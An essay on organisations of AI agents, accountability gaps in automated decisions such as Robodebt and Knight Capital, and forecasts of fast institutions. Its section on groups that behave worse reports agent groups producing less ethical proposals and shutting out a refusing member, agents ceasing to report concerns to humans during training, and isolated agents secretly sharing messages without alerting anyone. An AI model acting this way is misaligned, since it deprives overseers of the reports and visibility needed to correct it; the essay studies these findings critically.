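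A majority vote can still be less accurate than the best single model when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. With independent errors, a majority vote of 15 models would have been right 95% of the time even if each model had been right only 70% of the time.

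At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper suggests that the collective therefore in some sense "knows" the answer, but this doesn't follow. If the questions have four options each, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

When AI models agree, their confidence isn't a reliable guide to whether they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answer to hard science questions while both were confident. Agreement between two companies' models therefore isn't the same as a second opinion from an independent expert. The test had only 46 questions, so it doesn't show how often such shared errors happen.

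### From one agent to 1,024

An organisation is more useful when its members can build on each other's work. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft gave groups of agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. The researchers used the five hardest of the 200 tasks in the ProgramBench benchmark, which included rebuilding the video software FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc.

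No agent was in charge. Each one repeated the same cycle:

1. Read the goal, the others' progress and any messages.
2. Claim a piece of work, and settle any overlap with whoever else has claimed it.
3. Do the work, posting findings that others could use.
4. Test the result.
5. Merge it into the shared program.

The agents also kept a searchable log of what they had learned, including which approaches had failed. They all ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same instructions.

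On average, one agent's programs passed 19.3% of the tests. Groups of 8 passed 20.7%, groups of 32 passed 26.5% and groups of 128 passed 28.8%. On pandoc alone, the figure rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

Larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, 32 agents by the one-hour check and 8 agents by the 90-minute check. A single agent was still below 30% after two hours. Increasing the number of agents 16-fold, from 8 to 128, therefore cut the time needed to about a third.

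This speed takes a lot of computing. In six hours, 128 agents do 768 agent-hours of work, and going from 128 to 1,024 agents on pandoc added only four percentage points. Because the experiment held elapsed time fixed, it shows what an organisation can do when time is scarce and computing is plentiful, but not what one agent could have done with 768 hours.

The work records bear on DeepMind's open question. In a group of 32, several agents approved a change, another found a case in which it failed, and the group withdrew its approval until the author fixed it. In groups of 128, agents began to choose reviewers with relevant experience. With 1,024, several agents specialised in integrating other agents' work, and an agent with work to merge would ask a few of them and use the first to respond. So identical models can take on different roles because of what each has been working on. Zhan and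 colleagues describe this as cooperation that emerges with scale, but we can't tell from their observations how much it added to the scores.

Companies have run even larger groups. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. People chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and used another AI tool to carry insights between groups. Tao played a similar role in the Polymath project. OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how much using many agents helped.

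### Eight agents that never communicate

Measuring what communication adds requires a comparison with a group of the same size that doesn't communicate. Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, made this comparison with a model they had trained to work as a small company. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all running the same model. In training, they rewarded every agent for the group's total result, without estimating each agent's contribution.

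The study compared the eight-specialist organisation with two alternatives. In the first, eight agents each attempted the whole task without communicating, and another copy of the model read all eight attempts and submitted one. In the second, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as much text as the whole organisation.

The organisation beat the eight separate agents on 8 of 14 benchmarks and lost on 5, and its average score was less than one point higher. It did best on tasks that required dividing the work or combining the results, and led by 11.8 points on a set of professional tasks. The separate agents led by 7.8 points on searches for hard-to-find facts, where one of the eight attempts often succeeds and the selector can recognise the right answer. The single agent that wrote more recovered about four-fifths of the organisation's gain on the benchmarks where the organisation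 had beaten an ordinary single agent. So most of the improvement in quality came from using more computation, and relatively little from agents working together.

The clearer benefit was speed. The organisation finished nearly twice as fast as the eight separate agents and about three times as fast as the single agent that wrote more. On a set of command-line tasks, it took 32 minutes on average, compared with 106 for the separate agents. The separate agents take longer because each has to do the whole task, and the selector has to wait for the slowest and then read everything. A selector that started after six attempts would presumably narrow the gap. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from the agents' records, assuming a fixed writing speed and no queues for computers, so the ratio might differ in practice.

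Organisations of AI agents are slower than single agents at short tasks. On medical questions that took under three minutes, the organisation needed three times as long as one agent because it spent time hiring and planning. On research and engineering projects lasting up to 12 hours, organisations with two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes, though the final differences were small. Like human organisations, AI organisations therefore suit long projects better than urgent questions, but for them a project of half an hour may already be long enough.

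Models also seem to have to learn how to work in a group. Two other models did worse on 12 of 16 benchmarks as an organisation of eight specialists than alone, perhaps because they weren't used to the software. The trained model also scored lower on most of the coding benchmarks when it had eight specialists.

### What coordination costs

In Avalon-M1, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. Coordination grew more slowly than it would have if everyone had talked to everyone else, which is the assumption behind Brooks's law. During training, the chief executives started appointing lead engineers, whose share of hires on software projects rose from about 1% to 11%.

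These leads did most of the building themselves, and the others read their work. In this, the leads weren't much like the managers in Radner's model, who summarise their staff's reports. Any agent could read a colleague's complete work record, which a human manager can't do, but chief executives with a lead engineer mostly read the lead's.

The AI executive used an intermediary even though every record was available to it, which is some evidence against DeepMind's suggestion that such an executive could do without layers of management. The evidence is weak because the groups were small and the model, which had learned from human writing about companies, may have been imitating those companies.

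Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on projects such as building an online shop. They counted the tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that the agents used. Tokens per agent fell as the number of agents grew to about eight and then rose, and they attribute the rise to the increasing work of coordination.

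A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a project needs 64 units of text however many agents work on it, each agent needs 10 units of its own, and each agent needs another unit for every member of the team. Then *n* agents use

64 + 10*n* + *n*²

units in total, or 64/*n* + 10 + *n* each. The amount per agent is lowest with eight agents, at 26 units. But the total rises from 75 units with one agent to 208 with eight.

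Total token use rose throughout in the real experiment too. So eight is not the best number of agents for the job, and even an agent that did nothing would lower the average. A company needs to know how much better or sooner the shop gets built for the extra tokens, and the average measures neither quality nor speed. Wu and his co-authors also designed a team in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator. Its quality was competitive and it used about as many tokens as other systems, but it took longer.

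*SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful rule for deciding when to divide work, which is to compare how long the task would take with one agent and with several. One agent takes the sum of the times for all the parts. Several agents take as long as the longest part, plus the time spent rediscovering what the planning agent already knew and fixing results that don't fit together. If a task has four 10-minute parts, dividing it saves time as long as this extra work takes less than 30 minutes. If one part takes 31 minutes and the other three take 3 minutes each, dividing it can save at most 9 minutes.

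SquidAgent reduces the overhead by starting each worker as a copy of the planner's session, so the worker has a record of every decision so far. The planner also writes down shared conventions before the work starts. On nine tasks, the system was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Copying gives it a practical advantage that no human firm can match, since a new employee has to catch up by reading the minutes of earlier meetings.

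To apply the rule, the planner has to estimate the size of each part in advance. Models were bad at predicting how long they would take, because they tended to answer as if a human engineer were doing the work. They were better at predicting how much text they would write, so SquidAgent uses that estimate instead.

### Better rules or better models

An organisation that performs badly could buy a better model or change how its agents share information. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tests which change helps in which situation. He identifies four places where a collective can fail:

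- **Access:** the evidence never reaches the agent that needs it.
- **Admission:** the group accepts false reports, or counts one report several times because several agents repeat it.
- **Maintenance:** shared records go out of date, or agents distort them because nobody can catch them.
- **Action:** the evidence is there, but in a form that the deciding agent can't use well.

The test of access is a hidden-profile task for AI agents. It has 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, and no agent's cards are enough to find the right answer. Under the best rules, four workers each got four different cards, a program checked their notes against the cards, and a final agent saw all the clues in one table. A model with 8 billion parameters then got every answer right. When three workers had only two cards each, most of the decisive clues were missing and the model was right 26% of the time. In the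 main comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model with good rules beat a 70-billion-parameter model without them by 58 percentage points.

To test how to decide which reports to admit, Han had several reports repeat the same misleading cue. Voting and debate preserved the shared error. Checking each report against its original record put the small model 68 points ahead of the large one. This suggests that finding out where each claim came from is a better response to correlated errors than asking more models.

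The work on maintenance used simulated agents, some of which lied for their own benefit. Auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, and helped more than making the agents somewhat more capable. When auditors couldn't tell false reports from true ones, even harsh penalties made no difference. Han also gave two real language models the chance to misreport, and they were honest in all 2,400 decisions. The simulation provides evidence about how to deal with lying agents, but it doesn't show that an AI organisation would contain any.

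Agents' accuracy was also about 7 percentage points higher when they saw the selected passages in order than when they saw a structured summary of the connections between those same passages.

The rules become less useful as models improve. In three tests where a model could work out the same thing from the raw material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rules, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained some benefit and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot. Zarov and colleagues mention a similar result from a comparison of 260 arrangements of agents, where coordination helped less as the single agent got stronger.

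Han concludes that better rules help more than better models when the problem lies in how information reaches the decision, when the rules rely on something an observer can check, and when the deciding agent can use the result. This seems right, though he designed the puzzles so that the rules would supply what was missing, and real organisations won't usually see gaps of 58 points. A better model can do more with the facts it has, but it can't deduce the contents of a card that nobody passed on. Nor would it help an official whose staff never mention a flooded road.

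### Groups that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether models trained to refuse harmful requests behave at least as well in a group as alone. It used 12 tasks in which harmful choices could help achieve a business goal. In ten of them, agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. These scenarios came from cases in which US regulators had taken action against companies, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, agents wrote software, for example to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

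On average, groups scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics than a single agent running the same model. For Claude Opus 4.1, the ethics gap on the consultancy tasks was 2.9 points on a scale from 1 to 7. It was still 2.3 points after Shen and colleagues excluded cases where an agent had refused the task. AI did most of the scoring, but human raters who didn't know which proposals came from groups also found a gap.

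The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with a narrow subtask, such as estimating costs, lost sight of ethical limits on the whole project. And when one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. A human company can also ignore an employee who objects, but that employee can go to a regulator. Adding a simple review step didn't close the gap.

The results from Shen and colleagues show that testing one agent isn't enough to tell how an organisation of agents will behave. But the researchers chose tasks that rewarded bad behaviour, and they define good behaviour as following the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. The results therefore don't show that agent groups behave worse in ordinary work, or that every model has this problem.

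Avalon-M1's agents nearly always refused to do harm themselves, but as training went on they became less likely to report concerns to a human. In one simulation, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. An agent reported this to the people in charge in 77% of runs early in training, but in none by the end. In another, the agents could have taken control from a human committee but never did. However, the share of runs in which anyone raised a concern with an independent inspector fell from 100% to at most 7%. In a third, about an unsafe product, reporting fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, developers may be able to fix the problem by rewarding reports.

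The simulations reconstruct an incident that the laboratory had not planned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had shared messages without being asked to. Zarov and colleagues note that none of the agents alerted a human.

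## Cases of fast automated decisions that no one answered for

An accountability gap occurs when a decision causes harm and no identifiable person can explain it, reverse it or be held responsible for it. AI agents that stop reporting their concerns could create such gaps, but institutions have created them with much simpler technology. Official investigations describe four cases in detail, two in financial markets and two in welfare offices. None involved modern AI, and three relied mostly on fixed rules. In the fourth, a statistical model helped choose whom to check, but officials caused most of the harm by applying a harsh rule.

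### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm an asset manager began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, names the seller as Waddell & Reed.

According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have managed the sale personally or handed it to a broker, but chose a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The program took about 20 minutes, whereas the same firm had once spent more than five hours on a sale of this size, partly by hand.

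Trading volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought many of the contracts and then tried to sell them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyer has appeared.

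At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price rebounded. The pause didn't cover individual shares, and CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes some falling to one cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their earlier values, according to the regulators' final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

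The seller could have stopped its program at any time, but the program kept selling even as prices recovered. Regulators did not accuse the firm of an offence. They took 147 days to publish their final explanation, partly because trading firms had no standard way to record and supply data. A US court later convicted one man in connection with the crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had placed large orders that he intended to cancel, and experts still disagree about how much those orders contributed to the crash.

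### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped the function once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test whether the function still worked without it.

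In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight didn't require a second person to check. The new code reused a switch that had turned on the old function, so on the eighth server the switch still started that function, which had no way to detect when to stop.

In the 45 minutes after the market opened on 1 August, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The trades cost the company more than $460 million.

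Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Starting at 8:01 am, 97 automatic emails mentioned the fault, but employees didn't usually read emails of that kind. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits or sound an alarm. While the router kept trading, engineers tried to find the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

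The SEC charged only the company, which paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate that the rules required, after eight senior employees signed similar ones. He certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that he was supposed to certify that the firm's controls did comply. Knight is still the least troubling of the four cases, because investigators could establish exactly what happened and the company that made the mistake bore most of the loss.

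### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department used to compare the income that benefit recipients declared with tax records, and investigate the most suspicious discrepancies. Officers contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer, and reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, a computer compared the records and recipients were asked to explain any discrepancy online. If they didn't, the computer spread their yearly income evenly over the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt.

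Entitlement depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, so averaging could create false debts. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half. Each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight reduces the benefit by 50 cents (these rates are invented). She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she owes nothing. But averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. The computer calculates an overpayment of A$425 in each of 13 fortnights and issues a demand for A$5,525 plus a 10% penalty.

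Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the official inquiry's account of how the department removed the earlier checks. The department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. It left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the scheme's online version.

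Many people noticed the problem. In 2014 the social services department's lawyers warned that averaging might not be lawful. Officials then told the cabinet that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many false debts. The administrative tribunal overturned debts because averaging alone did not prove that money was owed, but the department corrected those cases and continued with the rest. In 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, and the department never asked them to finish it.

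The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, almost three years after the press reports, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.75 billion in debts. The inquiry heard of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The government paid compensation, but hardly any individuals were held responsible. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 claimants, which makes the average A$3,800 each. The inquiry had referred five officials and Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the original proposal and later became prime minister, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). NACC (2026) found that two of the officials had engaged in serious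 corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the cabinet submission, and the other had misled the ombudsman. The commission cleared Morrison and the other three officials.

NACC did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because their most important admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. The department had taken A$11,500 from one woman's bank account, and she called the decision not to refer them "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The findings also concern deception about the scheme, and nobody had to answer personally for the decision to send 20,000 unchecked notices a week.

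### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays many parents part of their childcare costs in advance. From 2013 its Tax Administration used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International (2021) reports that the model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a risk factor and gave the officials who examined an application no reason for its high score.

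The next steps followed from law and habit. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the costs, the Tax Administration usually reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €200 of her own contribution would have to repay all of it. Officials also labelled many parents as fraudulent or grossly negligent, which excluded them from the normal repayment plans.

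This harm spread over roughly a decade, much more slowly than Robodebt's, but reached tens of thousands of families. The courts could have stopped it, but the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families, and Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the Tax Administration, wrote in a memo that the agency had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020.

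In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament itself and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next cabinet. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the Tax Administration. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another.

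### A case with a language model

In early 2025 DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting unit, used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the program and published its findings that June. The program gave the model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The model marked more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars.

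The department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The engineer who wrote the program told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output. The department replied that its staff had reviewed every contract before cancelling it. If both statements are true, it is hard to say who decided to cancel the maintenance contract, or why.

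This is weaker evidence than the four official investigations, since journalists couldn't establish how much the model influenced any cancellation. It does show how easily a language model can take over the work of a first reader. Robodebt's programmers had to write an explicit rule, which lawyers could later prove unlawful, but "munchable" is so vague that nobody could prove the model had applied it wrongly.

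### Decisions that nobody can change

Dan Davies, a writer and former bank analyst, uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that separates the people who face the public from those who can change a decision, so that complaints don't reach anyone who can act on them. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he gives the example of 440 squirrels that arrived at Amsterdam's airport in 1999 without the right papers. Airline staff put them through an industrial shredder because government policy required them to destroy such animals. Whoever wrote the policy had presumably never imagined this shipment. Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

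Even without computers, organisations can make decisions that no one answers for, but computers make this easier. According to a critical opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), a program now sets the level of support for older Australians. A human assessor visits the person and enters the data, but can't override the result. Nothing indicates that the program uses modern AI. Assessors who can't override the result can't sell exceptions or keep them for people they like, but the rule becomes dangerous when nobody else can make exceptions either.

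Responsibility in these cases was also spread over many people. In Robodebt, lawyers, tribunal members and the ombudsman all raised the legal problem at some point, but none of their objections obliged anyone to stop. A minister could rely on his department, the department on an ombudsman's report, and the ombudsman on what the department had told him. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission attributed Morrison's failure to see that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

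Another explanation is that people defer to machines. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled experiments on decision aids, mainly in medicine, and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. But wrong advice from a person might do the same. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in three Dutch experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's.

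People probably accept a program's decisions more because of incentives than because of any special trust in computers. In Poland, job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help, and clerks changed its choice in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. A clerk saves time by accepting the program's answer, and nobody will blame her if it is wrong, but she has to justify herself if she overrules it.

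### When a thousand cases share one mistake

A wrong rule produces the same error in every case it fits, whereas a tired official's mistakes are scattered. Robodebt's averaging was hardest on people with irregular work, which is also a common reason for needing benefits. The errors also happen within a short time. The scheme originally covered 866,857 discrepancies, and at 20,000 notices a week the department could have written to everyone concerned in about 43 weeks. If the first appeal took a year to decide, the ruling would come too late to stop any of the other notices.

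Individual court cases could also end without a ruling on whether the rule was lawful. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before the court ruled on averaging. An organisation that can give way to everyone who sues may keep an unlawful rule in place as long as few people sue.

### Pauses and off switches

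Automatic halts work well when the situation is obviously abnormal and stopping does little harm. A five-second pause ended the steepest part of the Flash Crash. At Knight, a program that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it could have cut the connection within seconds. Since 2018 European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

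Halts can also push selling to other venues or cause it to happen sooner. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges continued. Some observers thought this sent sellers to venues with even fewer buyers, though others thought the slowdown helped. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt that took effect when prices fell by 7%. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, which caused the market to close twice in four days, and regulators abandoned the rule.

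Welfare officials could similarly decide in advance that a scheme stops if, say, more than 5% of appeals succeed, or fewer than half of the people contacted reply to the first letter. Robodebt's pilots would have failed the second test. Choosing the threshold is harder than in a market, and a department that depends on the savings will be tempted to make it too lenient. But late debt letters do far less harm than late benefit payments, so a scheme like Robodebt is relatively safe to interrupt.

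### Names, reasons and appeals

If nobody answers for a decision because too many people took part, an obvious remedy is to name someone in advance. Knight's certificate was meant to do this, but the chief executive signed something he had no good way of checking. A better example is the British bank TSB. When it moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts for days or weeks. Under British rules the bank's chief information officer was personally responsible for the work, and a regulator fined him £81,620 for not properly checking that a supplier was ready, though it took until 2023 to do so. He had the authority to delay the move, so it was fair to hold him responsible for going ahead.

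Outsiders can hold someone responsible only if they can find out what happened, which requires good records. In 2012, after the Flash Crash, the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build a single record of all US share orders. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

The people affected also need reasons they can understand. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, argue that machine learning makes this worse because it hides the people responsible behind an "algorithmic curtain". In their example, American banks once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and mainly Black, a pattern anyone could see on a map. Individual credit scores replaced this with millions of separate judgements, which are much harder for people to fight together. Robodebt's victims could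 at least compare letters and see that the department was treating them all the same way.

The European Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people are entitled to an understandable account of how an automated system used their data, and that a copy of the formula isn't enough. The case concerned an Austrian applicant whom a phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month. The ruling should help people with appeals, though an accurate account of a model with thousands of inputs may be little help to someone trying to work out what to correct.

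The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that governments tell people when a decision is automated, publish the rules behind it and give people a clear way to have it reviewed. Some of its less prominent recommendations deal more directly with how officials buried objections. It proposed publishing significant tribunal decisions, which would help people win later challenges, and requiring departments to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they hadn't. A stronger rule would suspend a method for everyone once a tribunal finds that the method can't prove a debt. A mistaken ruling would sometimes hold up a lawful scheme, but a quick appeal to a higher court could limit the delay.

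### Human review and European law

The most common remedy is to have a person approve what the machine proposes. European law already relies on this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

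Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". Judges have resisted this. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review of decisions to dismiss drivers had been little more than symbolic. The same year the European Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. But a court can examine what the reviewer did only after someone sues.

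The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include those that help decide who gets public benefits, loans or jobs. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must keep logs for at least six months. Overseers must also be aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the machine.

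These duties were due to apply to most such systems from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even if the duties had been in force, they would probably not have covered Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt as an extremely rigid set of coded rules. Article 22 has no such limit, and the Dutch risk model would probably fall under both it and the Act's duties.

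There is good reason to doubt that human review will catch most errors. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also warned that promising oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system and lets its designers blame the reviewer when the system fails. The experiments in which people working with an AI more accurate than they were did worse than the AI alone are another reason for doubt.

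Cost is a simpler obstacle to human review. If each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices had taken an officer an hour to read, the department would have needed about 570 full-time staff for that task alone. Most of the expected savings came from not employing those staff. An organisation that automates to save labour can usually afford only a brief review, the kind least likely to work.

Human review does sometimes catch a machine's errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had given staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could see other records, so they could judge the case independently. A Dutch official with an unexplained score had much less information. Reviewers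 probably do best if they form their own view before they see the machine's output, and if someone regularly adds known errors to their work to measure how many they catch.

### Slow institutions do harm too

Human officials can also cause harm without answering for it, so it would be unfair to compare automated decisions with an ideal official who is careful and ready to take the blame. In the 1970s and 1980s, British doctors infected about 30,000 people with HIV or hepatitis C through contaminated blood and blood products. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the authorities could largely have avoided this, and that governments had hidden the truth for decades. By then, about 3,000 people had died and almost nobody had answered for it.

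Human judgement can also be arbitrary in ways that are hard to detect. Jaya Ramji-Nogales and two colleagues (2007) found that in one US immigration court, a Colombian asylum seeker had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. A program would at least treat identical applications alike. Because Robodebt applied one rule to everybody, the government could identify the people it had harmed and refund all of them. If thousands of officers had each made their own mistakes, many of the victims would never have found out.

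So people can escape blame without speed or automation. Robodebt lasted as long as it did mostly because officials, working at an ordinary pace, spent nearly three years defending a scheme that critics had exposed in a few weeks. But IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. Both claims can be right. Although officials would have behaved just as badly over a scheme that reviewed 20,000 files a year, it would have reached far fewer people before it ended.

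### How long controls take

Danzig warns that AI will leave less time for regulation than markets and bureaucracies did, since societies developed their controls on those over centuries, alongside the institutions themselves. The market cases partly support him. US regulators acted quickly after the Flash Crash, approving automatic pauses for individual shares five weeks later. But the pauses didn't operate in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, when Knight's router started. Nearly two years before Knight's failure, regulators had also adopted the rule that it broke. Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that they complied.

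A control therefore takes longer to become effective than to become law, since each firm has to work out where its own systems could go wrong. The centuries Danzig cites also include long periods when nobody tried very hard. Markets got new safeguards within weeks because the people who lost money were powerful and everyone could see the losses, while welfare recipients have waited longer. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the Australian government, in its response to the Royal Commission, said only that it would consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Meanwhile, automation has spread. A 2024 study cited in Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* found it in every ministerial portfolio of the New South Wales government, where generative AI was still rare but officials had considerable interest in adding it.

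## Forecasts for societies whose institutions run at machine speed

Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers exposed it. If AI made the rest of society change ten times as fast, a mistake that took as long to correct would last through almost thirty years' worth of change at today's pace. Some writers conclude that institutions must speed up, and others that AI must slow down. Still others fear that very fast institutions would stop serving people, while sceptics expect society to absorb AI gradually, as it absorbed steam and electricity.

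### The case for faster institutions

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse work on how society should prepare for advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue roughly as follows:

1. AI that can replace human researchers will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.
2. Some of the results, such as new weapons, will force people to make important decisions that are hard to reverse.
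3. Governments will not speed up nearly as much as technology does.
4. People can't leave all of these decisions to later, more capable AI.
5. So they should prepare now, partly by building AI that helps institutions decide.

The first premise rests on AI research effort growing much faster than human research effort. Human effort grows by about 4% a year. Each year, the computing power available to run AI grows 2.5-fold and the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold, so the number of AI researchers that companies could run grows 25-fold. Suppose people and AI each do 100 units of research this year. Next year people do 104 and AI does 2,500, so the total rises 13-fold.

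Progress won't rise in proportion to research effort if researchers duplicate each other's work. In Charles Jones's model with λ = 0.5, a 13-fold increase in effort makes progress only 3.6 times as fast. But after another year of the same growth, total effort would be about 313 times its starting level and progress almost 18 times as fast, before allowing for problems getting harder. So the argument can still hold even if a lot of effort is wasted, provided the growth continues and research is limited by thinking.

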